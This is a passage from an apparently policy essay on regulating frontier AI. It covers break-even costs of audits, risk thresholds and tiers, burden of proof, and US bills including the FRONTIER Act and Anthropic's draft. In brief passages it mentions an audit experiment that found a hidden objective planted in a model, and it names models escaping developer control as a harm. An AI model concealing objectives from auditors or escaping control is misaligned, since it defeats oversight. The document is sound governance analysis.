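The evidence for disclosure to consumers is less encouraging. Chilson and Rinehart, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, cite an experiment in which simpler privacy notices barely changed what people understood or were willing to share. They argue that before imposing accountability measures, governments should show that a market has failed and that intervention would help. Reports to a regulator may work better than notices to consumers, because the regulator has experts to read them and can act on what they find.

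Nobody appears to have measured whether any accountability rule has reduced harm from frontier models.

### The break-even formula

A regulator can still make some progress without knowing how well a measure works. Suppose it costs C and each harmful event costs L. If the measure prevents n events on average, it saves n × L, so it pays for itself if

n > C/L

In the example, the yearly audit costs $40 million and each successful attack costs $500 million. The audit breaks even if it prevents 40/500 = 0.08 attacks a year, or one every 12.5 years. The estimated drop in the success rate, from 3% to 2.5%, would prevent 0.6 attacks and save $300 million. Even if that estimate were seven times too high, the audit would still save more than it costs.

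The same calculation works for the federal reporting rule. If each of the 15 companies paid the executive's highest figure, the rule would cost them a total of $12.2 million a year. It would break even by preventing one billion-dollar incident every 82 years. A regulator might find it plausible that the rule would do this, even without being able to estimate its benefit.

An audit prevents harm only if someone acts on its findings. Suppose an audit costs $400,000, one audit in 20 finds a serious fault, and companies fix half of these faults. On average, the regulator pays for 40 audits, or $16 million, to get one serious fault fixed. The audits are worthwhile only if each fix prevents more than $16 million of expected harm. If companies fixed every fault, the cost per fix would fall to $8 million. The power to order repairs could therefore double an audit's value without raising its price.

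The formula can also help with biological risk. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected safeguards to cut the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 1.25% to 0.4%. If they are right, safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If a regulator valued each life at $10 million, safeguards costing up to $8.5 billion a year would then be worth their cost.

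### Objections to weighing costs against benefits

If a possible catastrophe is large enough, the whole calculation could depend almost entirely on its probability, which is the number experts know least about. Suppose AI could cause a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, but only $10 million a year if the chance is 1 in 10 million. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss can be infinite if the probability of ever larger disasters falls too slowly.

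The break-even formula is of little use here, though people often argue that a regulator has to decide anyway and that a calculation at least makes the assumptions visible. A $40 million measure against the $100 trillion disaster breaks even if it lowers the disaster's yearly chance by 4 in 10 million. Nobody could detect so small a change, so supporters could claim that almost any measure passes, including a useless one. It makes more sense to compare measures with one another and choose those that reduce the risk most for the money.

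Many people think it is wrong to put a price on privacy or protection from discrimination. But if economists leave these benefits out, they effectively count them as zero, as happened with California's duties on automated decisions. A regulator can avoid this by stating the cost and letting elected politicians judge it. As drafted, California's duties had a first-year cost of $835 million, or about $21 per Californian. Where the law already forbids something, such as discrimination in hiring, the regulator can skip weighing costs against benefits and look for the cheapest way to enforce the ban.

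A measure can have a large total benefit and still be unfair if the people who pay for it are not the ones who gain. Developers pay for audits, but most of the people an audit might protect from an epidemic would never have used the model. Chilson and Rinehart trust customers to discipline companies in most cases, but accept that this may fail when a product harms third parties. Most of the catastrophic risks in this debate involve such harm, so their general case for relying on markets is weak here.

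The costs are also harder for small companies to bear. A $400,000 audit is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue but could ruin a start-up. Some respondents to NTIA's consultation warned that compulsory licences would protect large companies from new competitors. California and New York avoid much of this problem by exempting developers with lower revenue from most duties, but a small company's model can be dangerous too. A regulator could instead subsidise audits for small developers, which would shift the cost to taxpayers, who also receive much of the benefit.

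### How much to spend against an AI catastrophe

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. US government agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, meaning that people would together pay about that much for a reduction in risk that saves one life on average. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending about 5% of national income each year could be worthwhile, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

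For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least as high.

He then builds a model in which society gives up some consumption now to improve its chance of survival. It should keep spending until an extra dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. Under many plausible assumptions, the best amount in the model is more than 1% of national income a year, even if people care nothing about future generations. But if spending does little to reduce the risk, the best amount can be zero.

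Spending 1% of US national income would cost about $300 billion a year, or $6 trillion over 20 years, ignoring growth and interest. If each of 340 million Americans valued removing a 1% risk of catastrophe at $100,000, the total value would be $34 trillion. The spending would then break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.18 percentage points.

Jones makes a strong case that the cost of current accountability measures is no reason to reject them. Even $12.2 million a year for reporting is only about 1/25,000 of $300 billion. But Jones doesn't show that reporting or audits reduce the risk, or which measures a regulator should choose.

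### Collecting the missing data

Cost data would be the easiest to collect. By April 2028, California businesses must tell the privacy agency how many risk assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027. As the rules stand, the agency won't learn what those assessments cost or whether they prevented any harm. It could also ask businesses how much they paid outside firms and how many hours the work took, then compare the hours with its economists' estimate of 120.

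Regulators could record each serious fault an audit finds, whether the company already knew about it, and how long it took to fix. They could also plant faults to measure how many auditors miss. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective researchers had given a model. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. Repeating such exercises would show which kinds of audit are worth the money.

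Measuring a fall in harm requires a comparison group. Where thousands of businesses use similar systems, a regulator could randomly choose which to audit first and compare them with the rest a year later. If audits cut the share of businesses with a serious incident from 2% to 1%, the regulator would need about 2,300 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. California's rules cover more than enough businesses for such a comparison.

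This method won't work with only a dozen or so frontier developers. Regulators could instead test the same model before and after a company responds to an audit, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face-analysis software. They would need new test questions so the company can't prepare. They would also need reports of incidents that caused little damage, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because serious harm is too rare to show a trend. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 likewise concludes that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A wider definition of a reportable incident would add to companies' costs, but these would at least be easy to measure.

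## Choosing a threshold when the estimates are uncertain

Better data would narrow the estimates, but regulators will still have to judge some models whose risk could be above or below the limit. Suppose, in the invented attack example, that a law caps the expected loss a model may add at $1 billion a year. At the central estimate of the attackers' success rate, 3%, the model adds $0.8 billion and passes. At the upper end of the 2.1–6% range, it adds $2.6 billion and fails.

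With 120 attacks a year at $500 million per success, and $1 billion lost without the model, the model reaches the limit when the success rate s satisfies

120 × s × $0.5 billion − $1 billion = $1 billion

so s is about 3.33%. The regulator has to decide without knowing whether the true rate is above or below that figure.

### Turning the risk limit into a test of ability

Koessler and colleagues would use the $1 billion limit to work out how capable a model may be, and then decide mainly by testing its capabilities. In the example, this takes three steps:

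1. Analysts use the risk model to find the critical success rate, 3.33%.
2. They translate it into something testers can measure. Suppose criminals without AI manage to write working malicious software 25% of the time and complete the rest of the attack 8% of the time, for an overall success rate of 2%. If the model helps only with the software, the overall rate reaches 3.33% when criminals succeed at that step about 42% of the time.
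3. The regulator sets the capability threshold at 42%, or lower to leave a margin of safety.

The central estimate of 3% corresponds to a 37.5% success rate at the software step. If testers ran 480 simulated attempts and 180 succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 42%, and the model would pass. The pessimistic estimate of 6% would require a 75% success rate at this step, which these results would rule out.

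This is a large gain in certainty from a fairly small test, but it depends on the simulation resembling real attacks and the model not helping with the other steps. If either assumption is wrong, the model could pass the test and still exceed the risk limit.

A capability threshold can also become outdated when conditions outside the model change. Ziosi and colleagues note that such thresholds often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. If the number of attacks doubled, both with and without the model, the same 3% success rate would add $1.6 billion, but the model would still pass its capability test. A regulator who had derived the threshold from a risk limit could repeat the calculation and lower it from 42% to about 31%, while one who had picked 42% because it seemed dangerous would have no basis for choosing a new figure.

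### Sorting systems into tiers

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They propose several levels of expected harm, each with safeguards that the developer knows in advance. Tiers for the attack example might look like this:

| Tier | Added expected loss a year | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
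| Acceptable | Below $0.1 billion | Monitor for misuse |
| Risky | $0.1–0.5 billion | Add filters and checks on users |
| Dangerous | $0.5–1 billion | Add outside testing and stronger security |
| Unacceptable | Above $1 billion | Withhold the model |

The central estimate puts the model in the "dangerous" tier, so the developer may release it with that tier's safeguards. But the full range of estimates covers three of the four tiers. Caputo and colleagues therefore want safety buffers that match the likely measurement error and are larger in the higher tiers. With a $0.3 billion buffer below the top threshold of $1 billion, the model would count as unacceptable until the developer brought the estimate below $0.7 billion. A safeguard that cut the success rate from 3% to 2.8% would be enough.

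The developer could choose that safeguard from a menu, with the effect of each option measured in the same unit as the risk. Caputo and colleagues call this a risk budget, and expect it to encourage companies to invent cheaper safeguards. Or the regulator could prescribe the safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may work better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. Their example is protecting a model's weights from theft, which might be worth requiring whatever it costs.

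Developers would classify a model several times. They would first do so before training, using a forecast based on the planned computation, data and design, so that security was in place before there was a model to steal. Later classifications would use test results. A released model could also move up a tier if someone found a new jailbreak or a skilled criminal group appeared.

Tiers based on expected harm require evidence about attackers as well as models. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a promising place to start because its methods are well developed and victims report many attacks. Smaller harms should also appear first, since attackers with better tools will break into weak systems before well-defended ones. For harms that nobody can sensibly quantify, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions below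 it.

Four tiers are still useful when one model's estimates cover three of them, because a mistake among the lower tiers has limited consequences. If a regulator puts a model one tier too low, the model still gets some safeguards, and if the regulator puts it one tier too high, the developer wastes some money. Tiers alone don't resolve the uncertainty at the top threshold, where the regulator still has to choose between allowing release and refusing it.

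### Leaving a margin of safety

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from outcomes that society must prevent and sets thresholds well short of them. It aims for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err towards safety when data are scarce. A regulator would act when a model substantially increased the danger, before the increase became severe. For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, the paper suggests a capability threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. It also recommends that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because users can get round nearly all of them.

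Whether the example model passes depends on the size of the margin. If the regulator halves the limit to allow for error, the working limit is $0.5 billion, and the model fails because its estimated added loss is $0.8 billion. The regulator needs a larger margin if it wants to pass only models that would be within the limit even on the pessimistic estimate. The pessimistic estimate of added loss is 3.25 times the central one, so the working limit would be $1 billion ÷ 3.25, or about $0.31 billion.

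The regulator therefore needs to know how wrong the estimates tend to be, which is hard to establish. It also needs to know whether the legal limit already includes a margin. If legislators believed that $2 billion was intolerable and wrote $1 billion into the law to be safe, a regulator that halved the limit again would set it at $500 million, a quarter of what they considered intolerable.

Safety margins can multiply without anyone noticing. If five assessors each raise their estimate for one step of an attack by half to be careful, the final figure is 7.6 times too high. A regulator can avoid this by asking for best estimates at every step and applying one published margin at the end.

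The other danger is that a very cautious threshold forbids almost everything. Raman and colleagues accept this point. They would treat a small increase in ability as a signal to test further and invest in safeguards, because counting every detectable increase as intolerable would give developers a reason to avoid sensitive tests. They suggest setting firm lines for biological weapons earlier than for cyberattacks, because physical defences take longer to build than software patches.

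### Judging by the average or the upper bound

A limit on expected loss applies, strictly speaking, to the average over everything that might be true. That average is not necessarily the central estimate. Suppose analysts give a 50% chance to a success rate of 3%, and 25% each to 2.1% and 6%. The average added loss is then

0.25 × $0.26 billion + 0.5 × $0.8 billion + 0.25 × $2.6 billion ≈ $1.12 billion

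and the model fails. It fails because the high estimate is much further from the centre than the low one. If the analysts gave the two extremes only 10% each, the average would be $0.93 billion and the model would pass. A law that says "expected loss" without saying how to calculate it leaves this choice to whoever does the sums.

A stricter rule compares the threshold with the upper end of the range. The example model's upper end is $2.6 billion, so it clearly fails this test. Raman and colleagues list both the average and the upper end as options. If the range includes the threshold, they recommend collecting a larger sample to narrow the range.

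That could take a lot of testing. If 30 of 1,000 simulated attacks succeeded, testers could rule out only success rates above about 4%, so an added loss of $1.4 billion would still be possible. To show that a model with a true rate of 3% is below 3.33%, they would need roughly 8,000 simulated attacks. If the developer first improved the safeguards and cut the rate to 2.5%, they would need only about 1,300. Under an upper-bound rule, making a model safer can therefore take less work than proving that a borderline one is safe enough.

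When the range comes from judgement instead of measurement, a developer can pass the rule by being overconfident. If its experts say they are certain the success rate is between 2.8% and 3.2%, the upper bound falls to $0.92 billion without any new evidence. The regulator could counter this by having independent assessors set the range and checking how often their earlier ranges contained the right answer. It would also have to specify the confidence level, because a 99% upper bound is higher than a 95% one.

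### A band instead of a line

ALARP, a rule from British nuclear safety, applies between an upper and a lower risk limit. Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues mildly favoured this arrangement for AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated a level below which no more safeguards are necessary at 0.91, and the ALARP duty above it at 0.90. They rated a single threshold for unacceptable risk at −0.67.

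Suppose the upper limit is $1 billion and the lower limit is $10 million. The central estimate for the model falls between the two limits, so the regulator asks what else the developer could reasonably do. One option is a filter that costs $150 million a year and stops a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Success rate with the model | Loss the filter prevents | Added loss with the filter |
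|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | $126 million | $0.13 billion |
| 3% | $180 million | $0.62 billion |
| 6% | $360 million | $2.24 billion |

The filter costs at most 1.2 times what it saves, well below the factor of 10 that British nuclear inspectors use as a starting point for high risks, so the developer has to install it whichever success rate is correct. ALARP therefore lets a regulator make some decisions without knowing which estimate is right. It doesn't determine whether the developer may release the model, because the most pessimistic estimate remains far above the upper limit even with the filter.

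The band requires evidence about costs and about how well each safeguard works. Nuclear inspectors can often rely on established good practice instead, but the experts in the survey agreed (1.13) that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which AI capabilities. A developer could exploit this uncertainty by claiming that every further measure is too expensive. The regulator could start from the best safeguards that any comparable developer already uses, and require a company that wants to do less to explain why.

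### Finding a choice that works in many futures

All the methods so far need a best estimate, a range or a set of probabilities. Robust decision-making, which analysts use to plan for climate change and disasters, is meant for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, analysts test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success.

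To apply it to the example, we need to know the model's benefits. Suppose full release brings $1.5 billion a year in benefits. Releasing the model only to vetted customers brings $0.8 billion a year and cuts the added loss to a quarter of what it would be under full release. The table shows benefits minus added losses.

| Option | Success rate 2.1% | Success rate 3% | Success rate 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
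| Full release | $1.24 billion | $0.70 billion | −$1.10 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.74 billion | $0.60 billion | $0.15 billion |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best in the first two futures but does very badly in the third. The largest shortfall from the best choice is about $0.5 billion for restricted release, compared with more than $1.2 billion for each alternative. Restricted release also keeps the added loss to at most $0.65 billion, so it meets the legal limit in all three futures. The recommendation is therefore to release the model to vetted customers, and reaching it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a 6% success rate is.

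The analysts had to choose which futures to include. If they add one with a success rate of 20%, the largest shortfall from restricted release rises to $1.95 billion, and refusing the model becomes the safest choice by this measure. Analysts can therefore push the result towards refusal by adding a bad enough future, or towards release by leaving bad ones out. The method can still show which assumption changes the decision, so that the regulator knows where more evidence would help most. Here it would be worth finding out whether a 20% success rate is realistic. Ziosi and colleagues caution that the method is largely untested for frontier AI.

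### Thresholds that change with the evidence

A regulator could also set a provisional threshold and revise it as new evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats writing down a threshold as the start of a governance process, and proposes using Bayesian networks to connect the threshold to evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities, such as a model's abilities, the attackers' skill and the damage. The probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that lead to it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for the others.

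In the simplest case, only one quantity is uncertain. The analysts' probabilities for the three success rates are the starting point, and 200 simulated attacks provide the data to update them. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how likely the test result would be at that success rate, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

| | 2.1% | 3% | 6% | Average added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
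| Before the test | 25% | 50% | 25% | $1.12 billion |
| After 5 successes in 200 | 33% | 65% | 2% | $0.66 billion |
| After 10 successes in 200 | 3% | 42% | 55% | $1.77 billion |

The model passes on average with five successes and clearly fails with ten. The test is this informative partly because the analysts assumed that only three success rates were possible, and 200 attacks would be less conclusive if they had allowed a continuous range.

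New evidence changes the estimate in this calculation but not the $1 billion limit. That seems right, because the limit expresses how much harm society will accept, which a laboratory test can't determine. The margin should depend on how accurate the estimates are. As long as estimates may be too low by a factor of 3.25, the working limit is $0.31 billion. It could rise to $0.67 billion if better methods reduced the possible error to a factor of 1.5. The example model's estimate is $0.8 billion, so its developer would have to make it safer or wait until estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.25. Caputo and colleagues likewise want smaller buffers where measurement is better, but they want stronger proof before a buffer is reduced in the higher tiers.

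Provisional thresholds could end up only ever loosening. Developers have money and a reason to lobby for higher limits, while the people an attack would harm don't know that it would harm them. A regulator can reduce this pressure by publishing in advance what evidence would move the threshold and in which direction. It could also tighten the threshold immediately after a serious incident but loosen it only after a public review.

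Provisional thresholds also work much better when a release is reversible. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall published weights, so the decision to publish them must already meet the standard the regulator would eventually want to apply.

### Who has to prove what

The range from $0.26 billion to $2.6 billion proves neither that the example model is within the limit nor that it exceeds it, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

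| What the evidence shows | If the regulator must prove the model too risky | If the developer must prove it safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| The whole range is below $1 billion | Release | Release |
| The range includes $1 billion | Release | No release |
| The whole range is above $1 billion | No release | No release |

The burden of proof matters only in the middle row, but most frontier models may currently belong there. If nobody knows anything about a model's risk, a regulator who bears the burden must allow its release, while a developer who bears it must withhold the model.

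The burden of proof also affects what evidence people gather. Suppose the true success rate is 6%. About 200 simulated attacks would normally be enough to prove that the model exceeds the limit, but the developer controls access to the version without safeguards. The developer gains by delaying the test if the regulator has to prove danger, but if the developer has to prove safety, it can't release anything until it has run the test and shown the results.

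In the four older industries that Behrens and Özcan compare, the burden of proof falls on the company. British nuclear operators, for example, submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a plant is safe enough. They must update it when they make significant changes. Raman and colleagues recommend the same approach for frontier AI and hope it will encourage companies to release models in phases. They admit that writing a safety case for a general-purpose model may be difficult, because such a model has so many abilities and uses.

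Developers can reasonably object that this amounts to a ban if no available method could prove a model safe enough. The strength of that objection depends on the standard of proof. With the analysts' original probabilities, the example model has a 75% chance of being within the limit, so it would pass if the standard were "more likely than not" but fail if it were 95% confidence. The regulator could apply the lower standard to a small, supervised release and the higher one to publishing the weights. Evidence from the small release would then help the developer meet the standard for a wider one.

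Uncertainty can also justify a narrower restriction. Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators could bar a model from certain high-impact uses, such as healthcare or lending, while estimates of its risk in those uses remain very uncertain. The developer could still sell it for other purposes.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of these methods gives a reason to set the limit at $1 billion rather than $100 million. Caputo and colleagues argue that public deliberation and governments should settle that question, not private companies. The experts at their meeting agreed that the current mix of corporate, government and outside control was probably not the best, but the right mix remained uncertain.

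A legislature has the clearest mandate, since voters can remove its members, and it can attach penalties to the limit. But legislators have little time for technical detail and may prefer a vague phrase like "unreasonable risk" that every side can present as a win. An expert panel can compare the limit with those in other industries and spot inconsistencies between, for example, the limits for cyberattacks and epidemics. But its members have no special authority to decide how much harm other people should accept, and some may work for the companies concerned.

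In a citizens' panel, a randomly chosen group of ordinary people hears evidence, questions specialists and deliberates before making a recommendation. The panel could consider how much extra damage would be acceptable in return for the model's benefits, and whether to count lost lives, lost money or something broader. It shouldn't have to estimate the success rate of a cyberattack. Raman and colleagues point out that people may accept very different levels of risk depending on whether the measure is deaths or quality of life. A panel drawn from one country can't represent people elsewhere, because damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one.

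Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think, and the answers depend on the wording. A survey could accurately describe the $1 billion limit as costing each American about $3 a year or as doubling the damage from this kind of crime, and the two descriptions would probably get different answers. Researchers can instead infer what risks people tolerate from their behavior, such as driving. But drivers get something in return for the risk and can choose to stay at home, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model.

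Recent results are more about who should help set thresholds than about how much risk people would accept. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred mixed panels to governments or companies alone, and were neutral (−0.03) about leaving the decision to governments and companies together. When asked whose input should count, they rated academic and research institutions at 1.43, AI companies at 1.12, the people most affected at 1.04 and the general public at 0.66. Some experts worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

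That worry is more convincing for estimating risk than for deciding how much risk to accept. Specialists can better judge whether criminals would succeed in 3% or 6% of attacks, but they have no special knowledge of how much damage other people should accept. The parallel OECD consultation was open to anyone, but it drew only 45 participants, several of them experts who also took the survey, so its results can't be treated as public opinion.

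Whoever chooses the limit should also choose the rule for applying it. A legislature might debate whether to allow $1 billion or $2 billion in added losses, and then leave officials to decide whether to compare the limit with the central estimate or the upper one. In the example, the officials' decision changes the result by a factor of 3.25, more than the factor of 2 between the legislature's options.

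## Proposals for writing a threshold into law

A legislature that agreed on a risk limit would still have to write it in terms a court or agency could apply. The main American proposals since 2024 use words such as "unreasonable", "acceptable" and "imminent" instead of a maximum probability, and these words can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

Suppose everyone agrees that a hypothetical model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 5,000 people, and that it also speeds up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives a year. On average, it saves 40 times as many people as it kills. But the annual chance of that epidemic is 50 times HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, and 1,000 times the limit in ONR's draft principles for nuclear accidents that eventually kill 100 or more.

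### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The original version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban.

Neither bill tied "unreasonable" to a probability. In negligence cases, courts usually decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the danger against the usefulness of the activity and the cost of making it safer. If they applied the same test under these bills, a 1% chance of 5,000 deaths might be reasonable for a model that saves 2,000 lives a year, but not for one that only writes advertisements.

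The state's Attorney General would have had to prove the case, largely from the developer's own safety documents. Each ruling would have made the limit a little clearer for other developers. This approach lets courts respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee, but the first ruling might have come only after a disaster.

The LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* quotes a letter, attributed to Anthropic, that objected to enforcement before any harm had happened. According to the letter, nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent a catastrophe, so the law should focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes that actually occur. Legislators moved partway toward this position by limiting the largest fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

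Neither ban became law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York removed its ban from the RAISE Act. New York's disclosure rules are now substantially identical to California's, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI.

### A duty of care

The bipartisan Senate draft combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but the talks stalled before senators agreed on an exact standard.

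In general, a duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harming others. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the loss L multiplied by the loss's probability P:

B < P × L

If a precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, the right-hand side is the expected loss that it prevents. Suppose a filter would cut the yearly chance of the epidemic from 1% to 0.2% but would also slow some medical research, so that the model saved 1,980 lives a year instead of 2,000. The filter would prevent an average of 40 deaths a year from the epidemic, while the slower research would save 20 fewer lives, so the developer would have to install it.

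The developer could then release the model if no other precaution was worth its cost, even though the remaining risk would be ten times HSE's limit. A duty of care therefore works somewhat like ALARP without an upper limit.

This standard needs no agency to keep it up to date, because what counts as reasonable changes as better safeguards appear. But courts usually examine a company's precautions only after someone has been harmed and sued, and the plaintiff has to prove negligence. If damages came to $10 million per death, the epidemic would cost its developer $50 billion. Many developers could not pay that much, and a company has less reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. The Senate draft's power to block models would have helped, because officials could have acted before the epidemic.

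### Benefits that outweigh the risk

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, government-licensed private evaluators would judge whether developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines these as enough mitigation to ensure that "the anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Evaluators would have to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that followed in July, keeps the draft's definition almost word for word.

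If evaluators only compared expected deaths with lives saved, the invented model would easily pass. The yearly chance of an epidemic could be anything below 40%, because 40% of 5,000 deaths is 2,000, the number of lives the model saves each year. If it saved only 50 lives a year, the limit would be 1%. The definition therefore sets a different maximum probability for each model, and the most useful models may also be the most dangerous. Evaluators could give epidemic deaths extra weight, but the model would fail only if each one counted more than 40 times as much as an ordinary death.

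The definition also doesn't require the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it. A duty of care applies to each precaution separately, so it would require the filter.

Supporters of a benefit-risk test can point out that refusing this model would lead to 2,000 deaths a year in order to prevent 50. This is a strong argument if the estimates are right, and the FDA makes similar judgements about medicines. But unlike patients who take a risky drug, many victims of the epidemic might have gained nothing from the model. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate the benefits, and an evaluator who is good at testing for cyberattacks may know little about how many lives a research tool will save.

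The choice of baseline is a problem here too. If a rival's model already gave doctors the same help, the new one would save few additional lives, yet the definition does not clearly rule out counting all 2,000. The FRONTIER Act is more precise about risk. It excludes risks from information that people can already get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too.

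### What happens when a model fails the benefit-risk test

Evaluators would propose their own tests and metrics, and the Commerce Department would license only those whose plans it found adequate. Licensed evaluators would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Two evaluators with different methods could still disagree about a borderline model.

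Bullock considers the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, largely because Commerce could turn vague duties into detailed rules. He still opposed passing it as written because it would have overridden too many state laws. He also found it unclear what would happen if an evaluator judged a developer's safeguards inadequate.

The July bill partly answers that question. A developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about the evaluator's recommendations. The evaluator would then give an opinion on whether this was enough. Commerce could also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But the bill's penalties for developers cover matters such as failing to hire an evaluator, give access or file reports. They don't directly cover a failure to reach an acceptable level of mitigation.

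The July bill also covers fewer companies. The June draft required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to have an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act requires this only of developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. If a smaller company built the invented model, no licensed evaluator would have to weigh its benefits against its risk.

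### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

If an evaluator finds that a model fails the benefit-risk test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the evaluator must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model with or without a referral.

The bill borrows most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, including the severity figures and the requirement that the risk be foreseeable and material. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

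The word "present" could make this power very broad. The invented model poses a 1% yearly risk now, even if the epidemic is decades away or never happens. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend the model if a 1% risk counts as material. The definition doesn't mention benefits, so the Secretary could suspend a model even if it passed the evaluator's test. A court might instead decide that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be near, and then the Secretary probably could not act. Congress could remove this doubt by specifying a probability and a time period.

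Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
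3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on the basis of a new finding. A lasting 1% yearly risk would therefore need a new decision about four times a year.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These powers are much stronger than those any state has under its frontier AI law.

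The July bill would also give developers some protection, by making its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock notes that Anthropic had no due process and that those powers were not designed for frontier AI.

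### Anthropic's draft and proof in court

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

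Under this draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The hypothetical model would probably stay on the market. The epidemic it could cause is deadly enough, but a 1% yearly chance is about 1 in 1,200 in any month, which a court might not call imminent. The developer could also argue that blocking the model would lead to about 170 more deaths a month. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

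The burden of proof would matter most when the evidence was unclear. If experts could say only that the yearly risk was between 0.01% and 10%, the Secretary could suspend the model under the FRONTIER Act and defend the decision later, while under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until Commerce had won its case.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. The events of June make his worry about abuse reasonable. Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to take a model down first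 and argue about it afterwards.

How much speed matters depends on the danger. If a court took a month to rule on the invented model, the delay would add about a 1 in 1,200 chance of an epidemic. If a model had a 10% chance of escaping within a week, a month's delay could make the ruling pointless. A law could provide for immediate suspension in the urgent case and a full hearing in the other.

### How Anthropic's draft used California's figures

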